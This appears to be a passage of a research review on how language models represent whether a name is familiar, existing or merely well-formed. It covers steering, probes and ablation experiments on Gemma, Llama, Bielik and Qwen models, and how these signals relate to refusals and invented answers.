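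Recognizing a name takes more than recognizing its words. Every word in "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" is familiar, so the model has to detect that the combination is unfamiliar. "Joordan", however, may already be unfamiliar as a word. A single latent responds to both kinds of name, which suggests that it comes after word recognition and uses its results.

A model may also need different components to assemble a name than to assemble a word. As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied their attention test to ordinary pairs of words such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying the attention output moved the result only 6.2% of the way for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Michael Jordan" lies between these cases, since its two separate words together identify one person. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues,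 2025) found that information about which entity a name refers to occupies only a few dimensions in the early layers. That would fit with the model assembling the words, then identifying the entity, then registering how familiar it is, but no one has traced all three steps in one model.

Busigin and Pinter's method can't fill this gap because it compares each word with a single-piece version of the same word. That requirement excludes rare words and most proper names, which are the cases of interest here. The word and name experiments also mostly used different models and defined "unfamiliar" differently. Kaplan and colleagues used strings that mostly could not be real words, while Ferrando and colleagues selected their latents using real entities that the model could recall little about.

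A direct test would be to give the same model four groups of items: known names, fabricated names like "Roman Lewandowicz", common words like "selfishness", and well-formed new words like "friquishness". If the unknown-entity latent were active on both "Roman Lewandowicz" and "friquishness", it would be detecting novelty in general. Activity only on the fabricated name would be the first good evidence of a signal specific to missing facts. Gemma 2 2B and its sparse autoencoders are public, so the experiment would take few resources, but nobody seems to have published it.

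## Does recognising a name control whether the model answers?

A chat model that doesn't recognise a name may decline to answer or invent an answer. Steering can show whether changing the familiarity signal changes which of these the model does, but not whether the model normally relies on that signal.

### Steering with the unknown-entity latent

Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about obscure real entities. It declined some without any intervention, and almost all when they steered it with the unknown-entity latent, whether the questions concerned players, films, songs or cities. The same steering also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered refusals only slightly.

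They also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. From each row $w$ of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that points along the latent's direction $d$ (scaled to length 1):

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - (w \cdot d)\, d$$

After this change, no component could write along $d$, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that refusal depends on the direction, because the edit doesn't push any activation far beyond its normal size. But it also deletes whatever else the model writes along $d$.

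The latents came from sparse autoencoders for the base model, the version before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably taught the model to use an existing signal for refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent didn't lower refusals.

The size of the main effect depends partly on how refusals are counted. Ferrando and colleagues searched the responses for phrases typical of refusals. Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions and had a language model judge whether each response gave a real answer. By this standard, refusals rose from 33% without steering to 79% with it, while a phrase search counted 92% of the steered responses as refusals.

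Stronger steering doesn't always produce more refusals, either. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of a player called Leo Barnhorst. At strengths from 200 to 400, it refused to answer. At 500, which is within the range Ferrando and colleagues used, it described him as a professional soccer player, although their dataset contains only basketball players. At 1,200, its response began with a fragment of a word.

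Steering also affected recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that extract attributes from a name include one in layer 18 and one in layer 20. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one extracts words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other extracts "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the end of a known name with the unknown-entity latent, the heads attended to it less. Steering unknown names with the known-entity latent made the heads attend to them more.

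They compared this with steering along ten random latents. The top unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one of the ten in Gemma 2 9B. Reduced attention could explain why a model fails to retrieve an attribute, but not why it then declines instead of guessing.

### Refusal by default

Researchers at Anthropic found a possible explanation in Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024). They drew *attribution graphs*, which show how a model's features influence each other and the next word for one particular prompt. (These features are learned directions, much like sparse autoencoder latents.)

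When the model had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. The graphs suggest that this happens in three steps:

1. Features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant switch on a group of "can't answer" features. Refusal is therefore the default.
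2. The pieces of a name switch on "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. This too seems to happen by default for any name.
3. If the name is familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.

For Michael Batkin, the third step doesn't happen. The word "sport" in the question still pushes the model to name a sport, but the push towards refusal is stronger. For Michael Jordan, the known-entity features suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

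To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they weakened these features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make it decline to answer the question about Jordan.

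This is the reverse of Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-entity latent had a strong effect and the known-entity latent a weak one. A default refusal could explain the result in Haiku. If Jordan's own features keep suppressing the "can't answer" group, a small boost to that group may not be enough to make the model refuse. In Gemma, the difference may depend more on the particular latents, since each is only one of many directions related to familiarity.

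The evidence from Haiku has two weaknesses besides the small number of prompts. First, the researchers had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activations, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Second, they took the attention patterns as given when they built the graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that such graphs can't explain why a head attends to one position and not another. The graphs therefore could not have shown whether familiarity changes attention to the name, as it seems to in Gemma.

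### A familiar name with an unknown answer

If familiar names switch off a model's default of declining to answer, the model can answer wrongly when it recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

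Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the default pushes towards refusal with a strength of 3, recognising Jordan subtracts 5 and recognising Karpathy subtracts 4. The model then answers both questions, even if it has a stored answer only for Jordan, because the sum doesn't depend on whether it can recall a paper by Karpathy.

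Training a model to decline such questions is also difficult. The Karpathy error resembles what Cheang and colleagues call associated errors, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. They trained a model to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. It then declined only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate on new ones to only 33%. Cheang and colleagues suggest that the internal states behind these errors differ too much from subject to subject for the model to learn a common pattern.

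### Detecting a fake and refusing to answer

The signal may not lead to a refusal even when a name is entirely unfamiliar. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, published in June 2026, again used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Its probe detected fabricated entities perfectly, yet the model invented answers to most questions about them. The study therefore measured the angle between a direction that detects fabricated entities and one that produces refusals. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

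The researchers built both directions from lists of words. Each word has a vector in the model's output weights that makes the word more likely when added to the residual stream. For each direction, they averaged the vectors of the promoted words and subtracted the average vector of the opposed words.

| Direction | Promoted words | Opposed words |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
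| Refusing | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The cosine was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. The study treats this as a small but real alignment because two unrelated directions in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

But the lists share three words. "I" and "The" are on the same side in both, which raises the cosine, while "It" is on opposite sides, which lowers it. If all the word vectors had the same length and were perpendicular to each other, these overlaps alone would give

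$$\cos = \frac{1 + 1 - 1}{\sqrt{10 \times 8}} \approx 0.11$$

where 10 and 8 are the numbers of words in the two directions. Real word vectors are not perpendicular, so this is only a rough comparison. Still, it could explain why the study found similar values in four models (0.12 to 0.20) and almost no difference between Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. All these measurements used the same words.

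A second measurement avoids most of this problem. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for fabricated and real entities as the detecting direction. Its cosine with the refusing direction was −0.06, so the two directions do seem nearly perpendicular.

This doesn't determine how a model behaves, as the study itself acknowledges. Llama 3.2 1B (2024) had a cosine of 0.20 and refused every question about a fabricated entity. The steering experiments are more informative, and their results were mixed:

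- Amplifying the layer 22 latent for fabricated entities by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged and cost two correct answers about real entities.
- Adding the difference between the average activations made the model refuse less often.
- Adding the detecting direction from the word list reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, without a single refusal on 50 real entities.

One of the detecting directions gave some control over whether the model answers. It may work only because it makes openings such as "Unfortunately" more likely, in which case it is partly a refusing direction.

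The researchers also tried a direction rotated 15 degrees from the detecting direction towards the refusing one. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obvious fabrications such as "Karvistan" and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused for only one of 55 real entities. But the researchers didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In a preliminary test with 20 fabricated entities, rotation raised refusals only from 17 to 18, so the rotation may not have helped.

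### Why the results for one model differ

Ferrando and colleagues made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost everything by using one latent, while *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* amplified a different latent with no effect on refusals. The two experiments differed in the layer, position and strength of the intervention.

The layer may matter because steering has to happen before certain attention heads act. Ferrando and colleagues steered at layer 15, before the heads in layers 18 and 20 that attend to the name. Amplifying a latent in layer 22 is too late to change what those heads have already carried to the end of the prompt. But this can't be the whole explanation, because those heads are evidently not essential for easy facts. When the later study removed all attention from layer 17 onwards, the model still correctly answered 95% of a small set of questions about real entities.

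Che and Li provide the best evidence on steering position and strength because they varied both for the same latent. On ordinary questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 and never exceeded 31.7. The steering used by Ferrando and colleagues raised the latent to about 118.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Positions changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
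|---|---|---|---|
| About 118 | End of the name to end of the prompt | 33% | 79% |
| About 118 | End of the name only | 37% | 49% |
| About 15.5 | End of the name only | 37% | 38.5% |

The first row used a different sample of 400 questions from the other two rows. Even so, most of the effect disappeared when Che and Li changed only the end of the name. At 15.5, a high but natural value, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from no effect. They also showed that the method can detect an effect at natural values, because setting a separate refusal direction to its average value for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 percentage points on another test.

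The strengths are harder to compare across the studies. Ferrando and colleagues added a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector in one layer. The later study added the word-list direction at only about a fifth of the residual-stream vector's length, but did so in each of layers 20 to 25. If all six additions carried forward in full, they would total about 1.3 times that length. Amplifying a latent, by contrast, multiplies its existing activation, so it has no effect where the latent is inactive.

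The two studies don't contradict each other, because they intervened on different directions at different places. Familiarity may still influence refusals even though an intervention with one latent failed.

### Complete control in a newer model

The strongest steering results come from Gemma-4-12B, a 2026 model. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* used 42 well-known Polish athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 fabricated ones. The familiarity direction was the average activation for the well-known group minus the average for the two unfamiliar groups. The experiment added or subtracted this direction in layer 30 at every position while the model generated its answer.

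| Athletes | Steered towards | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Unfamiliar | 24% | 100% |
| Obscure or fabricated | Familiar | 73% | 0% |

After steering towards "familiar", the model gave fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. The changes were about 39% of the length of the residual-stream vector in the first row and 13% in the second, much smaller than those in Gemma 2 2B. They were repeated at every position, though, which adds to their effect. Changes of the same size in random directions garbled the output and never produced a refusal, so the result isn't just a reaction to any large disturbance.

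The study also built a refusal direction from layer 44, and its cosine with the familiarity direction was −0.14. The negative sign is expected, since one direction points towards familiar names and the other towards refusals. The two directions are about as close to perpendicular as those in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, but in this study the familiarity direction controlled refusals completely. It worked better than the refusal direction, which lowered refusals on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36% but did not raise them on well-known ones.

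The experiment covered only one model and one type of entity, and it built and tested the directions on the same people. The familiarity direction may also capture popularity or spelling. As the study notes, steering at every position doesn't show that the model's own response to a name leads to its refusal.

Steering can also make a model decline both the questions it can answer and those it can't. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) gave models a passage with each question and steered them along a direction for "unanswerable". At the highest strength, the models declined about 97% of the unanswerable questions and 95% of the answerable ones. Likewise, making a model decline questions about well-known athletes doesn't make it better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

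### Does the model use the signal on its own?

To find out what the signal does in ordinary use, Che and Li took 148 pairs of questions, each with one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and swapped the signal's natural values between the two questions in each pair. Gemma 2 2B declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 percentage points more often than those about known ones.

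If a latent caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown entity to the known one should make the model decline more often, and copying it the other way should make the model decline less often. Che and Li also tested a broader familiarity direction, again defined as the difference between average activations, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the share of the natural difference that each exchange accounted for.

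| What they exchanged | Refusals added for known entities | Refusals removed for unknown entities |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

A share of 0.12 is only about 3 of the 27.7 points, and none of the four results for single latents is clearly different from zero. The familiarity direction had much larger effects, but the pattern differed between the models. In Gemma, removing the signal for unfamiliar names prevented over half of the extra refusals, while adding it to known names produced only about a quarter of them. In Llama, adding it produced nearly all of them, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the model carried the same information.

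The same test gave much clearer results for grammar. In the small model Pythia 70M, exchanging 147 features related to subject–verb agreement accounted for about 95% of the difference between singular and plural verbs in both directions. This shows that the test can identify features that a model uses. It doesn't show that grammar is easier to locate than familiarity, because 147 features spread over six layers naturally have more influence than one latent at one position.

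Changing a direction at a single position may also understate how much the model depends on it. When Che and Li removed their separate refusal direction at one layer and position, refusals fell by 6 points, compared with 45 when they removed it everywhere. This may be why removing the unknown-entity direction from all the weights had such a large effect for Ferrando and colleagues, while exchanging the latent's value at the name did not.

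Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used an entity's common name instead of a rare alias. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity latent's value recovered none. The model evidently uses other information at that position to retrieve the facts.

The components that produce refusals may be too weak to change the outcome, even if the signal reaches them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for these components in ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the score of the most likely first word of an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first word of a refusal. A positive result means the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the models then did in 97.6%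 of cases.

The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to typically about 5% of the attention heads and MLPs. Those that pushed towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that pushed towards declining acted later and often did not reverse the result. Strengthening the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but strengthening the second group even a thousandfold barely reduced unsupported answers.

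This seems to conflict with the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default, but the models and methods differ. The questions were also about missing passages and problems without a definite answer, so different components may handle unfamiliar names.

Researchers have shown that they can control refusals by changing how familiar a name appears to a model, but they have much less evidence that the model's own familiarity signal normally has this much control. The best evidence, the 0.61 for Gemma 2 2B, comes from a broad direction that may include more than familiarity.

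A model can also have the signal and never decline to answer. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* found no refusals in 1,600 answers each from Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B, although probes could distinguish real from fabricated names in all three. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time when asked about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Its training seems to have made it cautious about biographies in particular, so whether it declines depends on the kind of question as well as on how familiar the name is.

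## Does the signal track existence, familiarity or spelling?

Suppose a probe gives "Robert Lewandowski" a higher score than "Roman Lewandowicz". The score could depend on any of at least three differences: only Lewandowski exists, only his name appears often in training text, and a researcher made up the other name.

A model learns about the world only from text. Whether something exists can therefore affect the model's activations only through what people have written about it, or through its name if real and invented names are formed differently. The model cannot distinguish a real village that nobody has written about from an invented one with an equally ordinary name.

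### Famous, obscure and fabricated names

Comparing obscure real names with fabricated ones comes closest to testing whether the signal tracks existence, because the model should know little about either. Grzegorz Brzezinka made this comparison in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (July 2026), using the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 fabricated Polish athletes, and the same numbers of cities, writers and musicians. He asked four Bielik models about each name in Polish ("Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence.") and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt.

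Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured *dispersion*, which is how evenly a layer's activity is spread over its MLP neurons. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, its share of the activity is

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective number of active neurons} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Four neurons that each have an activation of 1 give an effective number of 4. If one activation rises to 3, the effective number falls to 1.7 because that neuron dominates. Recall was expected to concentrate activity in fewer neurons. Brzezinka also calculated the entropy of the shares and reported whichever measure worked better, at its best layer. The table shows the AUROC for athletes.

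| Bielik model | Famous or fabricated? | Famous or obscure real? | Obscure real or fabricated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Across all four domains, dispersion separated famous names from fabricated ones at 0.95 to 1.00 and from obscure real ones at 0.96 to 1.00. Obscure real and fabricated names were much harder to tell apart. If the signal tracked existence, the results would be nearly reversed, with scores close to 1 for obscure real versus fabricated names and close to 0.5 for famous versus obscure real names.

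The scores in the last column are still above 0.5, but choosing the best layer and measure inflates every score. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels of the famous and fabricated athletes and repeated the selection, one shuffle in 20 reached 0.70 to 0.72, depending on the model. The groups in the last column are the same size, so a similar threshold should apply. The smallest model's 0.699 could easily be chance, but the scores of the two largest models are too high for that. Probes also did better than dispersion on this comparison, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.91.

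The activations therefore differ somewhat between obscure real athletes and fabricated ones. The models may have read a little about the real athletes, or the fabricated names may be built slightly differently. Brzezinka treats the 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper limit on how much spelling contributes to separating famous names from fabricated ones. The contribution could be larger, because the fabricated names could differ more from the famous names than from the obscure ones. They do differ more in length. With the smaller models' tokenizer, obscure athletes' names have about as many subword tokens as fabricated ones, and famous names have fewer.

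Name length can't explain the results of the two larger models, which use a different tokenizer. With that tokenizer, the number of subword tokens separates famous from obscure athletes at only 0.518, while dispersion separates them at 1.000 and 0.971. All these names are real, so this is strong evidence that the signal responds to familiarity.

Gemma-4 provides more evidence, because many of the famous Poles are strangers to it. Its two versions answered fully correctly about only three and seven of the 42 famous athletes. Dispersion separated famous from fabricated names at 0.92 or better for cities and writers, but at only 0.66 to 0.87 for athletes and musicians. Both families saw the same spellings, so a signal that depended only on spelling should have been about as strong in Gemma-4 as in Bielik. (Their tokenizers differ, so the comparison isn't exact.)

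The larger version, Gemma-4-12B, also behaved as if familiarity mattered more than existence. It refused all five times when asked about 28 of the obscure real athletes, 24 of the fabricated ones and seven of the famous ones. Jung and Gonen found that models decline questions about rare real things and nonexistent things in similar ways, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting a typing error. For common things, they more often acknowledged that the thing exists but declined to give the requested detail.

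### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Brzezinka also tested whether the Bielik models could describe the famous athletes correctly, asking about each one five times and having Claude Opus 4.8 check the answers. The table shows how many of the 42 athletes each model described correctly all five times.

| Bielik model | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 2 | 16 |
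| 7B | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 19 | 33 |

The strict scoring counted some answers as wrong only because they were cut off at the length limit. The lenient scoring ignored these cut-offs and harmless omissions but still penalized invented achievements. A common error was to identify an athlete correctly and then add a false title, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

The smallest model didn't answer fully correctly about a single famous athlete under the strict scoring, although a probe could separate famous from fabricated athletes in its activations with an AUROC of 0.991. Recognising a name evidently takes much less training, or a much smaller model, than storing reliable facts about its bearer. (Famous and fabricated names are an easy contrast, so familiarity itself may still improve with size in ways that this test can't detect.)

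The activations also did not reliably predict which famous athletes a model would describe correctly. A probe on the 11B model had the highest AUROC, 0.93, but its data included only nine incorrectly described athletes. The AUROC was only 0.58 for the 1.5B model, which had the most even split between correctly and incorrectly described athletes.

The Bielik models almost never refused to answer or hedged. Of their 2,520 answers, 1,680 were about obscure or fabricated athletes, yet an audit found only two refusals, both from the 11B model, and one hedged answer. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma-4-12B often refused under the same instruction.

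### Ten bands of popularity

If the signal measures familiarity, it should rise gradually with popularity. Brzezinka tested this in a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, with 1,200 real Polish entities and 240 fabricated ones. Within each domain, Brzezinka sorted the real entities into ten equal bands by one year of Polish Wikipedia page views.

The twelve models came from four families. Bielik was built for Polish, PLLuM consists of existing models trained further on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual with no particular focus on Polish. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the three most popular bands of entities from the fabricated names. The *Spearman correlation* measures how closely the ranking of real entities by probe score matches their ranking by page views. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they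 are unrelated.

| Largest model of each family | Correlation with popularity | AUROC, real or fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.57 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.28 | 0.903 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.859 |

The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 in the seven Polish-adapted models and never exceeded 0.11 in the other five. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since Bielik's smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) reached 0.35. The best evidence that Polish text made the difference comes from comparing PLLuM with the models its developers started from. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one case and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other.

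Two details of the method complicate this pattern. The probes were trained on popular entities, which partly ties their scores to popularity, although the same training method produced almost no such connection in Qwen3. Dispersion, which needs less training than the probes, showed a smaller difference between the families, with Gemma-4-12B at 0.19 and the smallest PLLuM model at zero.

Page views also only approximate how often something appears in a model's training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two for OLMo, whose training data is public, and found a strong correlation. But it found that page views and similar measures become unreliable for obscure entities, which matters for the lowest bands here.

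The models also answered correctly more often about popular entities. Bielik 11B was correct 6% of the time in the lowest popularity band and 68% in the highest, while Qwen3 14B reached only 16% in the highest. After controlling for page views and entity type, the probe's score still helped predict which entities these two models would get wrong, so it contains some information about each model's knowledge that popularity does not provide.

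### What do the probes read in Gemma-4 and Qwen3?

Qwen3 can recall very little about these Poles, and its probe barely distinguishes the popular ones from the obscure ones. Yet the probe separates real names from fabricated ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A probe learns whatever cue best separates its training examples. If Qwen3 can recall little about even the popular Poles, familiarity can't have been much of a cue, so the probe probably relied on something else.

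The signal most likely tracks how the names were built. This is an inference, since no published experiment has tested it directly, but several results support it. A classifier given only short sequences of letters from the names reached 0.786 without using a language model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* sorted real from fabricated entities with 83% accuracy using only the length of each name's input vector.

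Checking that invented names are unused may select for unusual names. Brzezinka discarded any name that had a page on Polish Wikipedia or appeared in its text. Names that combine a common first name with a common surname are the most likely to belong to somebody notable, so the remaining names probably had rarer parts.

The probes beat the letter classifier by 0.07 to 0.15. The figure of 0.786 is better understood as a minimum for what the naturalness of a name can reveal than as the ceiling Brzezinka describes. A language model was trained on far more Polish names than the dataset contains, so its activations could reflect that a surname is rare or doesn't suit a first name. Brzezinka acknowledges that the study didn't control for how common the parts of each name are or how likely they are to be formed in Polish, so spelling remains a possible explanation.

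Another plausible explanation is that a model encodes whether a name appeared in its training text, but not how often. The probe's score would then be equally high for popular and obscure entities, because every real entity in the study has a Polish Wikipedia article and training text often includes Wikipedia. Qwen3's probe also ranks the few entities that the model usually describes correctly above the others, with an AUROC of 0.91, so it must detect some familiarity, although that figure is very uncertain because there are only seven such entities.

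Probes in other studies vary widely in how much they rely on surface cues. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) used a probe to decide whether names in different scripts refer to the same thing. In one version of the test, the probe was about 93% accurate in one language and 94% in another, but a simple comparison of spellings did slightly better. Where that comparison gave the wrong answer, the probe was right 25% of the time in the first language and never in the second.

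The probe in *Structured but Silent* (2026), which predicted what capabilities a request would require, was more robust. Its accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94% to 60% when the requests contained misleading wording, while the accuracy of a classifier based only on the words fell from 83% to 39%. In both studies, the probe scored very well on the ordinary test, and only cases with misleading surface cues showed how much it depended on them.

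### What the controls rule out

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* controls well for name length. Brzezinka chose the fabricated names so that their subword token counts would not reveal them, and these counts separated real from fabricated names at only 0.49 to 0.52 across the tokenizers of all four model families.

The wording of the question mattered in the first study, which asked "who is" about people and "what is" about cities. Some probes trained on cities worked poorly on people, with AUROCs as low as 0.64, and probes trained on people also lost accuracy on cities. Brzezinka then asked "What do you know about ...?" about both cities and writers. With the same wording, probes trained on writers separated famous from fabricated cities almost perfectly in every model (AUROC 0.999 or better). Probes trained on cities still lost some accuracy on writers, scoring 0.82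 to 0.98, so wording was only part of the problem for those probes.

Brzezinka also replaced the Polish question with an English one. Probes trained on one language and tested on the other kept 96 to 101% of their AUROC when separating famous names from fabricated ones, and 92 to 100% when separating famous names from obscure real ones. English questions didn't strengthen the signal in Gemma-4, so difficulty with Polish questions doesn't explain its weaker results.

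In that test, the probes had been trained on the same names in the other language. When Brzezinka also changed the names to ones not used in training, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% of their AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93%. Some of what the Gemma-4 probes had learned was apparently specific to the names in their training data.

None of these language tests rules out spelling as the signal. The names stayed in Polish throughout, so a probe that relies on their spelling would work with either question. It would also work on unseen names if the researcher had built them the same way.

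### Familiar things that do not exist

Neither of Brzezinka's studies includes familiar names that refer to nothing real. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used such names to separate familiarity from existence in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They compared statements about well-known fictional things, such as Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, with statements about invented places such as "Norminsk" and "Eustapor". One set of invented words roughly matched the letter-pair frequencies of real names, and the other those of fictional names.

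The researchers put 100 statements of one kind before a true statement and asked 21 open models whether the true one was correct. They counted how often a model rejected a true statement that it had accepted without the added text. For city locations, the median rate was 27% after fictional statements, and 51% and 53% after the two sets of invented statements.

None of these added places exist, so existence can't explain the difference. Letter pairs can't easily explain it either, since the invented names in one set matched the fictional ones. But the statements differed in more than the names. "Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" contains several familiar words and a real ocean, while "Eustapor is located in Oklanian" does not. The experiment also measured how the added text disturbed other answers, which is only an indirect test of how a model processes a name.

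Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found single neurons in Qwen2.5 7B (2024) that respond consistently to particular entities. For each of 200 popular entities, they looked for the neuron that was most strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. Reversing and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama reduced a measure of the model's recall about him from 1 to 0.12, but left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. Suppressing an entity's neuron had a similarly specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities, including the Norse god Thor. A model can therefore recognize a mythical figure in the same way as a former president.

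Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did various forms of "FBI" and the name of Paris in several languages. This counts against a pure spelling explanation. But Madrid also shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan shares one with the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, and the researchers measured at the end of the name, so these neurons may partly detect a final word. The effects were weaker in other model families.

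### Crossing form, existence and familiarity

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies all three properties independently. It would need eight groups of names, all of one type so that the same question fits every name. For English place names, the groups could look like this:

| | Ordinary English form | Unusual English form |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, exists | Manchester | Dnipro |
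| Familiar, does not exist | Winterfell | R'lyeh |
| Unfamiliar, exists | Ashwellthorpe | Bwlchgwyn |
| Unfamiliar, does not exist | "Ashwickthorpe" | "Bzarshk" |

Winterfell comes from George R. R. Martin's novels and R'lyeh from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Ashwellthorpe is a village in England and Bwlchgwyn one in Wales. The other two names are made up. A large model may have learned about the villages, so researchers would have to test each model first and replace any village it has learned about.

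The table below gives the AUROC each hypothesis predicts for ranking names of the first kind above names of the second. An AUROC of 0 means the signal always ranks names of the second kind higher.

| Kinds of name compared | Signal tracks existence | Signal tracks familiarity | Signal tracks ordinary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester, Winterfell | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Manchester, Ashwellthorpe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
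| Ashwellthorpe, Bwlchgwyn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dnipro, "Ashwickthorpe" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Winterfell, Bwlchgwyn | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first three comparisons each change one property. In the last two, the properties conflict, which makes it harder for a probe to succeed by tracking the wrong one. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* included a few comparable names, such as Vanuatu, which is real but sounds invented, though it had too few to distinguish the hypotheses.

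Real signals will probably give values between these extremes, because a signal can depend on several properties at once. With equal numbers of names in each group, researchers can estimate the separate contributions by fitting

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_E E + b_F F + b_P P$$

where $E$, $F$ and $P$ are 1 if the thing exists, if its name is familiar and if the name has an ordinary form, and 0 otherwise.

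A probe trained on names like Manchester and the invented "Ashwickthorpe" could learn either existence or familiarity, since both separate the two groups. Testing it on Winterfell, which is familiar but fictional, and Ashwellthorpe, which is real but obscure, would show which it had learned. The public latents for Gemma 2 2B would avoid part of this problem, since researchers could test them on the eight groups without training anything new.

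Familiarity needs its own measurement. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses one open-ended question per entity and gives credit only for specific facts. A model may recall one fact about a person but not another, so asking for a single fact would underestimate familiarity. The question also includes a short description, such as a person's job and field, to distinguish between people with the same name, such as Wei Zhang. Researchers would have to ask this question separately from the prompt used to measure activations, because the description would affect them.

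Matching familiar and unfamiliar names on their whole-name probability under the model would remove some of the familiarity that the experiment is supposed to measure. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that a name's probability rises with its Wikipedia page views, with an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models. It would be better to match first names and surnames separately. For example, researchers could swap surnames among obscure real people, so that every first name and surname occurs equally often in the real and fabricated groups. They would then have to check that the new combinations don't belong to anyone who could appear in the model's training data.

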